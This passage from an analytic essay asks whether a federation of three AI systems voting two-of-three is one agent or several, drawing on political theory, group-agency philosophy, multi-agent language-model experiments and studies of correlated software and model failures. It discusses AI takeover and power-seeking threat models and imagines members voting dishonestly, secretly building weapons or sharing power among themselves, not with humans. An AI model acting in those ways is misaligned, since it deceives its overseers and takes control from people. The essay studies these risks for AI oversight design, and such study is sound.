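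The merged runner wins because a bad knee does no harm to the spare knee. Waser was worried about a catastrophic change to an AI's goals, which is more like an infection because merging would let it spread. His partitions make sense for that kind of failure, and they also give the structural reading a firmer basis than the feeling that separate machines are separate things. If A's goals can go wrong while B's stay intact, and B can then act on its own goals, A and B are in a real sense two deciders, even though they share a voting rule.

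### The case against a unitary AGI

Others defend plurality by describing the dangers of a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book, uses the term "AGI singleton" for an AGI that displaces civilisation and dominates the world, and describes two dangers of such a system.

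The earlier danger comes before anyone has built such a system. If a nuclear-armed state believes that another state will soon control an AI able to conquer the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the AI would never have worked. The other danger comes after a successful takeover, when everyone's future depends on the values of one entity. The Foresight paper points out that humans have disagreed about values since philosophy began, so nobody knows what values to give it.

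They propose instead to extend the arrangements by which civilisation already works. They regard civilisation as a kind of superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of countless specialists, though they say it has no utility function and never has to agree on any one thing. New AI systems would join as further participants, cooperating voluntarily and holding one another in check. They model this on the US Constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other. They think the resulting friction was worthwhile, because the aim was to avoid tyranny rather than find the best possible policy.

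This is a good argument against building a lone ruler, but it supports the model federation less than it first appears to. The Foresight paper argues that each participant should be small compared with the rest of the world, so that it gains more from the common framework than from breaking it. It warns that voluntary cooperation could collapse if one entity grew to nearly the size of the rest of the world. A, B and C are far above that size.

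The danger of a first strike might also return. If three rival states each build one member, none of them needs to fear conquest by the other two acting alone. But an uninvited fourth nuclear state would see three allied systems about to become unstoppable, and would have the same reason to attack as before. Inviting every nuclear state to build a member would reduce this danger, though a larger federation would need a different voting rule.

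### Negarchy and the American states-union

The example of the US Constitution concerns the looser union that Deudney studies, not the modern United States that came after it, which has a strong central government and is plainly a single state. He argues that students of international politics have usually offered a choice between anarchy, in which states answer to nobody and risk war, and hierarchy, in which somebody rules and may become a despot. Deudney finds an intermediate arrangement, which he calls negarchy, in an older republican tradition that took both dangers seriously. In a negarchy the parts restrain one another. They are too closely bound to be independent, and no centre is strong enough to rule them.

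Deudney quotes John Locke on why despotism deserves as much fear as disorder. Locke thought a person was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 individual men. People who fear a singleton have much the same worry about an AI.

Deudney's historical case is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. He argues that it lacked the monopoly of legitimate violence that would have made it a full state, but that its members had given up too much autonomy to form a system of independent states. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited in the 1830s, saw "twenty-four small sovereign nations" alongside the union government. Every state had an equal vote in the Senate, which James Madison called a means of preserving the states' remaining sovereignty. Vetoes also prevented a bare majority from overriding everyone else.

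The Union closely resembled the model federation. Its states kept militias, as A, B and C keep their own hardware, and a common procedure settled some questions and left the rest to the members. The Union is also relevant to Wendt's claim about halfway arrangements because it lasted 74 years, longer than the Soviet Union did.

The design of the American presidency counts against the structural reading. The delegates who wrote the Constitution considered having two heads of the executive, like the two consuls of ancient Rome, but decided on one because armies in the field need a single commander, as the Roman disaster at Cannae had shown. Even a government built on restraint gave one person the power to direct it where speed mattered most. A federation that had to stop a pathogen before its makers released it would face similar pressure to put one system in charge.

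The Union broke down in stages. It had kept the peace between slave and free states partly by admitting new members in pairs. Then Minnesota and Oregon joined one after the other as free states, and southern leaders came to think they could recover their position only by expanding into the Caribbean. War began in 1861. The historian James McPherson, whom Deudney cites, observes that Americans generally treated "United States" as a plural noun before the war and as a singular one afterwards.

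The breakdown fits the stability dilemma uncomfortably well. The restraints relied on a balance of strength, the balance shifted, and the side losing ground tried to leave. War followed, and then a much more centralised state, so the middle ground disappeared. The parties also fought over whether a member may leave, a question the model agreement leaves unsettled too. Slaveholders were the minority that benefited most from the vetoes, which shows that an order can be excellent at restraint and still protect something terrible.

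The Union's collapse after 74 years does not count against Deudney's claim that it was neither a state nor a state system while it existed. If anything, the change that followed supports him, since the Civil War could hardly have turned the Union into a nation-state if it had already been one. The quarrel that destroyed the Union was about slavery, and there is no reason to expect that quarrel among AI systems, though they may well quarrel over something else.

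Historians do not treat the whole period as one settled system. *“Federalisms” and Union* (Gordon-Reed, 2024) reviews a book by the legal historian Alison LaCroix, who argues that the idea of "concurrent power" was central to constitutional argument between the founding era and the Civil War. She says this set those decades apart from both the founding and the postwar period, and that the main battles were over who could regulate commerce. Her account supports Deudney's view that the later United States was a different kind of order, and it also suggests that the middle ground he describes kept changing.

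Scholars also disagree about whether the arrangement could be repeated. Deudney thinks it depended partly on conditions of its time and place, but he sees possible lessons for the European Union and for the control of nuclear weapons. *The Extra-National State*, a law review article, similarly argues that theories of association which Americans rejected in the nineteenth century may suit the European Union. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the system could work internationally. The history shows that a negarchy is possible, but it is little evidence of how long one made of AI systems would last, because it offers only one main case, which arose in particular circumstances.

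### The view from outside

Deudney's case also contains the main objection to the structural reading. In a footnote he mentions the many aggressions of the United States against Native American peoples. The checks between the states and the central government can't have mattered much to those peoples. Similarly, a federation that can suppress every rival acts as a single agent towards everyone outside it. If A and B close a laboratory, the effect on its owners is the same as if one system had closed it.

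Even Drexler's wording partly supports the objection. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler criticises safety plans that call for a dominant agent, "or an equivalent collective system", strong enough to suppress dangerous competitors everywhere. The model federation is arguably such a system. He believes that systems could together, without any world-dominating agent, make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, but he adds that this may require human coordination that is hard to reach.

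Several parties can act as one in some respect without being one agency. If three cement companies fix their prices, a builder is no better off than under a monopoly. Yet each company still decides where to build its plants, whom to hire and what to do with its profits, and a new product might lead them to compete again. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* similarly describes the American Union after 1789 as both a unit and a system of units, and therefore not exactly either.

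The blocking federation also differs from a typical singleton in what it can do with its power. If the deadly pathogen evolved in a bat colony instead of a laboratory, nobody would have built a weapon, so the members would have nothing that they may jointly stop. Each of the three could offer advice, which might differ from the others', but they could not order a quarantine or ration a vaccine, as a world government could. The federation would be supreme over weapon builders but have no collective response to a natural disaster that killed as many people.

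This reply works only if the federation's supremacy is confined to weapons. If the members may act against any AI system that grows strong enough to displace them, whatever it is doing, nobody outside has an alternative to them. The fact that they can only stop things is then less reassuring, because they can stop every possible successor. A drafter who wanted to keep the federation clearly short of a singleton would therefore have to deny them that authority and let a fourth system grow in power without limit, provided it built no forbidden weapon, even though that system might then become the singleton.

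## The case that unity is a matter of degree

A third position holds that a federation can be more or less of a single agent, whereas both cases so far treat unity as a yes-or-no question. On this view, a federation can be one agent on some subjects and several on others, and it can become more or less unified while its rules stay the same.

The European Union negotiates trade agreements as one party, but each member state decides for itself whether to send soldiers abroad. Whether Europe is one power or 27 therefore depends on the issue. Likewise, the blocking federation decides as one body about weapons sites and as three about everything else.

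Bostrom's definition of a singleton is compatible with unity being a matter of degree, although the word "single" sounds exact. A definition can set a threshold on something that varies smoothly, as the law does when it makes people adults on a particular birthday even though they mature gradually.

The graded view needs a way to measure unity, or it implies only that every group is somewhat unified. Several tests could do this, and a group could easily score high on one and low on another. Copies of one language model have the same training and much the same values, but a thousand copies answering a thousand strangers are not acting together. Allied armies under a joint command may have little in common and still act as one.

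### Whether the number of systems matters

For some purposes, it may matter little whether a federation of AI systems counts as one agent or many. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the danger that AI systems will gain power their builders never meant them to have. Carlsmith judges this danger by whether nearly all humans permanently lose power, and many systems could bring that about as well as one. He therefore thinks the risk is broader than the takeover by a single agent that people sometimes assume it requires.

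He compares humans with chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, and human groups compete with one another, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests, whichever company or government wins. People living under A, B and C could be in a similar position even if the three systems constantly disagreed and no two of them ever voted together twice in a row.

Carlsmith points out that the comparison is limited, because people will control much of the process of building AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. People would also write the federation's coordinating agreement, so they could try to keep some power for themselves in it.

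The number of systems still matters on Carlsmith's view, because it may affect how likely humans are to lose power. He notes that a system seeking power might have to contend with other such systems, or might cooperate with them. Having three members is useful protection if B and C would stop a faulty A, but not if all three would rather share power among themselves than leave any to humans. Someone who accepts his view will therefore value plurality only to the extent that it helps humans keep power.

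Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also avoid separating individual systems from collectives in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might develop from roughly human ability to superintelligence. They point out that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running in parallel. They require any superintelligence, whether an individual or a collective, to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

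They describe a range of forms such a collective might take. One is a huge number of nearly identical sub-agents that share what they learn and cooperate closely. Another is a shifting population of diverse specialists that organises itself through something like a market. Human organisations usually need many layers of management because people can exchange only so much information. They suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, in a fairly literal sense, so a collective of AIs could be far more centralised than any human organisation of its size. They think it is more useful to ask which forms would arise in which situations than which form will win.

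All this is speculative, and Genewein and colleagues say that researchers have a poor understanding of emergence in groups of agents. Ignoring the line between individuals and collectives also suits their purpose better than a drafter's, because someone can study how much a system can do without counting the agents in it, but someone drafting a voting rule has to decide who gets a vote. If A runs as a million copies and B as one large system, the two-out-of-three rule still gives them one vote each, which makes sense only if the million copies count as one.

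### Conditions for a group agent

A test for when a group becomes an agent in its own right comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it as three conditions that any agent must meet:

- it has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals;
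- it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks many companies, courts and states do too. Cooperation alone is not enough, however. Striking workers act together and may share an intention, but he holds that the agents are still the individual workers.

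*Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups form judgements, adds that a group needs some organisational structure for doing so, such as a voting procedure or a protocol for deliberation. A court with several judges has such a structure, while a crowd of pedestrians does not.

The model federation passes List's test for a group agent. When A and B vote that the evidence against a laboratory meets the standard, the federation forms a judgement. Its list of forbidden weapons gives it a goal, and it acts on the judgement and the goal when it closes the laboratory. C's dissent makes no difference, because List allows for deep and lasting disagreement among the members of a group agent.

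List's reason for believing in group agents also suggests a way of grading them. He argues that if social scientists can't make sense of a company's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have provisional grounds for thinking it really is one. A government might want to predict whether the federation will close one of its laboratories. If A, B and C decide every case afresh, the government does best by studying each member separately and counting the likely votes. If they instead keep a shared file on every site, follow precedent, and stand by old rulings even after a builder has replaced one of the members, the government will learn more from the federation's past decisions than from the members' individual habits. The more of the federation's behaviour those decisions explain, the stronger the case for calling it an agent.

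A, B and C remain agents when the federation becomes an agent, just as employees do when they join a company. The model may therefore contain four agents rather than one or three. To apply Bostrom's definition, we then have to decide which of the four is at the highest level. It could be the federation for decisions about weapons, and each member separately for anything the agreement leaves out.

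### The discursive dilemma

A group with a good voting procedure can still reach contradictory judgements. Suppose the drafters change the agreement so that an intervention requires two findings: that the site is making a forbidden weapon, and that intervening would do less harm than leaving the site alone. A affirms both. B agrees that it is a weapons site but thinks a raid would release the pathogen. C thinks a raid would be harmless but believes the site makes vaccines. A majority therefore affirms each finding, but only A affirms both, so a majority also rejects intervention.

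| | Is it a weapons site? | Would intervening do less harm? | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member votes carefully and consistently, yet the federation as a whole finds that both requirements for intervening are met, that together they are sufficient, and that it should not intervene. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma.

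Such a conflict between majorities need not be rare. If each member's answers to the two questions were independent coin tosses, 6 of the 64 combinations would produce it, or about 9 per cent. Auditors who look at the same evidence would agree more often than chance would predict, so the real figure might be lower, though further requirements would give the majorities more chances to conflict.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat the members alike, settle every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. The problem is therefore not specific to majority voting, and a group that wants to be consistent must give up at least one of the other requirements.

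The federation could vote only on the two requirements and deduce whether to intervene. It would then intervene, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it voted only on whether to intervene, it would hold back, but without an agreed reason that it could apply to the next case. It could also require unanimity before accepting any statement. This prevents contradictions, but in the example the federation would reach no view on anything, and one faulty member could block every decision. Or the members could compare each new vote with their earlier ones and decide together which answer to revise when they conflict.

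All of these remedies except voting only on the final question bind the members to something beyond their separate opinions on the question at hand. A coherent federation needs a rule for which answers take priority. If it decides related questions at different times, it also needs a record of its past answers so that it can apply the rule to them. The two-out-of-three vote includes neither the rule nor the record.

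List and Pettit see this as a sign that a group can have a mind of its own. If the federation deduces its decision from the two requirements, it intervenes against the wishes of most of its members, so nobody can infer its decision from their opinions about intervening. Other philosophers reply that the decision still follows from the members' opinions on the two requirements and a rule they adopted, so there is no need for an extra agent. They also point out that members can anticipate the result. B, which opposes a raid, could prevent it by dishonestly voting that the site is not a weapons site. Such dishonesty would be especially harmful in a body of auditors, whose reports are useful only if they are true.

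The dilemma barely arises for the original blocking federation, because its members vote on one question, whether the evidence meets the standard. A governing federation would have to answer many connected questions. If two members vote to spend more on monitoring, two vote to keep taxes level and two vote against borrowing, the resulting budget may not add up. A federation with wider powers would either face pressure to adopt the kind of mechanisms that make a group more of an agent, or contradict itself more often.

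### Vetoes and incomplete preferences

Unity of purpose raises a similar problem. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee whose members all have a veto can lack complete preferences without being irrational.

Suppose that A and B jointly own 10 satellites and 10 ground stations, and each can veto any trade. A cares only about the number of satellites and B only about the number of ground stations. If somebody offers them two ground stations for one satellite, A vetoes the trade, which would leave them with 9 satellites and 12 stations. If they had started with 9 and 12 and somebody offered the reverse trade, B would veto it. The committee therefore keeps whichever holdings it started with.

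The committee neither prefers one collection to the other nor is indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit. Likewise, if the committee were indifferent, it would give up the 10 and 10 for the 9 and 12 plus one more ground station. But A would still veto that trade, because it would still lose a satellite.

People often argue that advanced agents will act as if they maximised one utility function, because otherwise others could exploit them. For example, a trader might lead an inconsistent agent through a series of swaps that left it with less than it had at the start. This doesn't work on A and B, because they never accept a trade that leaves either of them worse off. So a group can avoid this kind of exploitation without a single set of preferences, which supports the view that the federation could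 remain several agents however intelligent its members became.

Wentworth later argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. A committee of this kind passes up gains that its members could get by committing in advance. Suppose A and B know that tomorrow they will be offered, with equal probability, either three ground stations for one satellite or three satellites for one ground station. If they wait, one of them will veto whichever offer comes. If they agree today to accept either, A has an even chance of losing one satellite or gaining three, so it expects to gain one. B likewise expects to gain one ground station, so both should agree.

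Once they have signed, they treat a satellite and a ground station as equally valuable, at least for these trades, as a single agent with a simple utility function might. More such contracts would fill more of the gaps. But the argument works only if the contract holds. When the offer of ground stations arrives, A stands to lose a satellite and would like its veto back. If nothing stops A from using the veto, the committee will act as it did before the contract. Here too, how far the members act as one depends on how reliably an agreement binds them.

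The model federation has no vetoes over interventions, because any two members can outvote the third. Majority voting removes the gaps but can make the group's preferences circular. Suppose the members must choose between inspecting a site, disabling its machinery and closing it. From best to worst, A ranks the options inspect, disable, close; B ranks them disable, close, inspect; and C ranks them close, inspect, disable. Two members then prefer inspecting to disabling, two prefer disabling to closing, and two prefer closing to inspecting. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore determines the outcome. A single agent with preferences like these would seem badly confused.

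Each member would regain a veto if the drafters required all three to approve an amendment. The federation might then act as one agent when it applied its rules but deadlock when it tried to change them.

### Members with different beliefs

Even if members agree to act on a single policy, that policy may not pursue a fixed goal. Andrew Critch, who with Krueger proposed operational separation as a way of counting AI systems, proved a result about this in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for parties with different goals and beliefs who share one machine. The parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one party and at least as good for the rest, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

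If the parties have the same beliefs, the answer is an old one from the economist John Harsanyi: give each party's utility a fixed weight and maximise the total. Critch showed that when their beliefs differ, the weights have to change as the machine makes observations. Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability which that party's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. In symbols, the machine maximises the sum over all parties *i* of

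*w*ᵢ × Pᵢ(observations) × Eᵢ(utility of *i*, given the observations),

where *w*ᵢ is the starting weight, and Pᵢ and Eᵢ are the probability and the expected value according to party *i*. A party that predicts well gains influence over the policy, and one that predicts badly loses it.

Suppose members A and B start with equal weights. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that sensors will detect signs of a new weapon this month, and B puts the chance at 40 per cent. If the signs appear, the weights are in the ratio 80 to 40, so A has two thirds and B one third. If they do not, the ratio is 20 to 60, so A has one quarter and B three quarters. If both repeated these predictions each month for five months and the signs appeared every time, A would have about 97 per cent of the weight.

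B would accept such an arrangement because, as in a bet, both sides expect to win. A estimates that it has an 80 per cent chance of ending the first month with two thirds of the weight and a 20 per cent chance of ending it with one quarter, for an average of about 58 per cent. B estimates about the same average for itself, so each prefers the shifting weights to a fixed half.

The model federation's rule gives every member one permanent vote. Critch's result implies that members with different beliefs could all expect to do better under a policy that gave more influence to those who predicted well. If they adopted such a policy, they would act more like a single agent, since one formula would determine everything they did together. But the formula would give more and more weight to the best forecaster's goals, and after enough good forecasts, the other members' goals would have almost no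 weight.

Whether that is good depends on which member forecasts best. Predicting well is no evidence of caring about people, and a member that secretly built weapons would be very good at predicting where they would appear. Critch's theorem also applies only to parties that have bound themselves to a joint policy, and does not show that A, B and C would agree to one. If they began with the same beliefs and shared all their evidence, there would be no reason for the weights to change.

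### An experiment on groups of language models

The tests so far are based on a group's rules and its members' opinions. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tries to detect a collective from its behaviour alone. He looks for synergy, meaning information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, suppose a lamp has two switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and lights up when exactly one of them is on. Someone who sees both switches knows whether the lamp is lit, but seeing only one gives no clue.

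Riedl used a guessing game in which each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, do not see one another's guesses and do not know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 54 and ten agents all think alike, they may swing between ten fives, which make 50, and ten sixes, which make 60. To win, some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

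In the main experiment, groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the game under three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the first, the agents received only the instructions. In the second, each agent also received an invented persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl used several measures because none was sufficient by itself. One compared how well the group's total error predicted its next error with the sum of how well each individual guess predicted it. Another measured synergy between pairs of agents. A third measured how much the guesses of three agents together revealed about the group's next error.

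When the groups were pooled, the first two measures showed signs of synergy in all three conditions. But on the first measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The pooled result was weakest for the groups told to think about others (*p* = 0.02, against *p* < 0.000001 in each of the other conditions).

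The third measure differed much more clearly between conditions. It was indistinguishable from zero in the first two and strongly positive in the third (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents in the third condition also developed the most distinct and stable roles. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed group. But most of the integration came from alignment between pairs of agents, and including a third agent with the most informative pair added almost no information.

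Greater integration did not clearly make the groups better at the game, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information the agents have in common) predicted success by itself. They did so only in combination, each increasing the benefit of the other by about 27 per cent on the scale Riedl used. He takes this to mean that a good group needs both a shared aim and different contributions, as human groups do.

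Riedl found similar patterns with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, although some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about what to do. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. All of these models are now old, and the study used only one game. Riedl warns that synergy is not evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness, since very simple systems can have it.

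*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends wider use of this kind of test, because researchers often credit the success of AI teams to an effect greater than the sum of the parts. The experiment shows that a line in a prompt can change how integrated a group is. The builders of A, B and C might therefore make the federation much more of a unit by telling each system to consider what the others would do, without changing the agreement or connecting their hardware.

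It would be harder to decide what score the federation should have. Suppose that A, B and C decide by majority, and that each votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Together, the three votes give 1 bit of information about the result, because they determine it. Learning that A voted yes raises the chance of a yes result from 50 to 75 per cent, which gives about 0.19 bits, and the same is true of B and C. Taken separately, the votes give about 0.57 bits in total, so the federation's score is the difference, about 0.43 bits. Three strangers voting under the same rule would get the same score.

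Now suppose the members are perfect copies and always vote alike. Any one vote reveals the result, so the parts add up to 3 bits while the whole still provides only 1, and the score falls to −2. The score therefore ranks the copies as less unified than the strangers. Riedl acknowledges that redundancy can push one of his measures below zero, which is one reason to use several. In a federation of auditors, a very low score could be a warning, because members that always vote alike can't correct one another's mistakes.

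## Whether the member systems fail independently

The main safety argument for a federation is that when one member goes wrong, the others will still be right. In a simple version, from a message by Waser that Yudkowsky answered in 2004, three friendly AIs outvote a fourth whose change to its own goals proved catastrophic.

Waser's scenario assumes favorable conditions. The mistaken AI is still mostly friendly, so it accepts the vote, and the other three have not made the same change. But the first AI had tested the change before adopting it. If the others had run the same test, the change would presumably have passed again, and AIs in close communication might well share anything that looked like an improvement. All four would then have made the same mistake, and a vote would not have corrected it.

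### Redundancy inside one system

Yudkowsky answered with his example of the messengers who can pool their organs. With three organs that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the merged runner loses the fewest messages:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of losing the message |
|---|---|---|
| One runner | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| Two separate runners | 0.271² | 7.3% |
| One merged runner with two of each organ | 1 − (1 − 0.1²)³ | 3.0% |

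A bad knee in one runner and a bad heart in the other would stop both separate runners but not the merged one. Only two failures "in the same place" can stop the merged runner, and those would have stopped the separate pair as well. Yudkowsky concluded that the merged runner is at least as reliable as the pair, and that a society used to sending several messengers might reject him out of habit.

He also guessed that the merged runner would probably beat a dozen separate ones. This is wrong if each runner has three organs, because twelve separate runners would all fail on only about one journey in six million. It is right if each has many organs. With 100 organs, each still failing 10 per cent of the time, at least one of a dozen separate runners would deliver the message about once in 3,000 attempts, while a merged pair would deliver it 37 per cent of the time. A mind able to protect the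 world would probably have many parts that all need to work, so the guess may be reasonable for AI.

The example assumes that each organ fails independently of the others, including its own spare, and that a failure stays where it started, although a corrupted goal might spread. It also assumes that the machinery joining the runners is dependable, because two separate runners do better if that machinery fails more than about 4.5 per cent of the time.

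A merged system with duplicate parts must also be able to tell which part has failed. If two copies of its moral judgement disagree, it isn't obvious which copy is broken. A third copy could break the tie, but the design would then be a small federation inside one machine.

This suggests sharing data across the federation but keeping the members' methods of judgement separate. Suppose A has poor data and sound judgement, while B has good data and poor judgement. Neither can recognise a weapon alone, but A could with B's data. Sharing data is therefore useful as long as each member can check it. Sharing a method of judgement is riskier, since a mistake in the method may not be visible.

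### Common-cause failure

Waser and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to arrange the spare parts, but both arrangements require that any failures be independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one cause, such as a flood that ruins a generator and the backup beside it.

Suppose that A, B and C each fail in 1 per cent of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in a million. If instead a tenth of each member's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once, they fail together in about 0.1 per cent of cases, or one in a thousand.

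Each member still fails 1 per cent of the time, so testing the members one by one would not reveal that they share a cause of failure. Adding members would hardly help, because ten members with that same cause would still all fail together in about one case in a thousand.

The shared cause makes it a thousand times more likely that all three members fail, but only about four times more likely that the two-out-of-three vote is wrong. The vote is wrong whenever two members make the same mistake, which would happen in about one case in 3,400 with independent failures and one in 800 with the shared cause. The vote would still be wrong one-eighth as often as a single member.

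### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The figure of a tenth is invented, and finding out how much real systems share takes an experiment. The best-known one concerned N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used. Supporters of the method expected programmers who worked apart to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they do.

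In one experiment, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar reflections, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

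The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million further test cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

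All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they can't be explained by the programmers having taken the same class. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected by chance.

Many careful people might make some of these mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Because the rest of their code differed, one such program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, but the first failed every test that the second did.

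When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This suggests that keeping builders apart can't remove every cause of shared failures, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone who attempts them. Telling a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory may be one of those parts, so three organisations that had never communicated could still build systems that misclassified the same laboratories.

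### Replies to the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working without a prescribed method, that the problem was small and that 200 tests were too few. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-program experiment, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

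Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

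The reply's strongest point is that others had confirmed the result. David Eckhardt of NASA led a group, including one of the critics, John Kelly, that studied 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics preferred. This group also found that the failures were not independent, and later published the work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The criticism about scale is harder to dismiss, because all these programs were small and written by students.

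Hatton (1997) accepted the result but asked how much it mattered. His article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, reanalyses the Knight–Leveson data and concludes that several diverse programs are significantly better than one state-of-the-art program, even though their failures overlap.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that, in the Knight–Leveson data, a two-out-of-three vote failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed roughly 600 times less often. Voting was therefore well worth having, but it gave only a small fraction of the protection that independence would predict.

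Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the advantage of voting would last as programs improved. In the NASA data, single programs failed about six times in a thousand under one set of conditions, and the vote was 64 times better. Under the conditions in which single programs were most reliable, they failed about four times in 100,000, and the vote was only twice as good. The Knight–Leveson data showed the opposite trend, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell in advance which to expect. If the NASA pattern held for a federation, voting would help least when its members were most reliable.

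More testing may not settle whether the member systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a federation fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million realistic trials without a failure. For a task such as detecting engineered pathogens, there are not enough real examples to run that many trials.

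### Correlated errors among language models

Several recent studies have looked for the same problem in language models, the existing systems most similar to A, B and C. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the Helm leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

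One study measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where every question has three wrong answers, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Models agreed more when they shared a company or an underlying architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.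 The builders of A, B and C would all want very capable systems, and this trend would make those systems less likely to fail independently.

Kim and colleagues also found that when one model marked the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. If B audits A, B will similarly tend to miss the mistakes they share.

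Two models may give the same wrong answer because it is tempting, so their agreement does not prove that the models are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this by estimating how often other models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, and using that rate as the baseline for each pair. This separates unusually similar models from unusually misleading questions. Either could still produce a wrong majority in a federation.

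Models that make the same mistakes can outvote a model that has the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

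Comparing models two at a time can also miss the worst failures, in which all of them fail together. Suppose that A and B each fail half the time, independently. In one design, C fails whenever A and B both fail or both succeed. In a second design, C fails whenever exactly one of them fails. In both designs, C fails half the time and any two members fail independently of each other, but all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first design and never in the second.

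Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures it on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only about 2 per cent. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the estimate rests on 17 problems and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. Even so, auditors who compared three systems only two at a time could miss a weakness that all three share.

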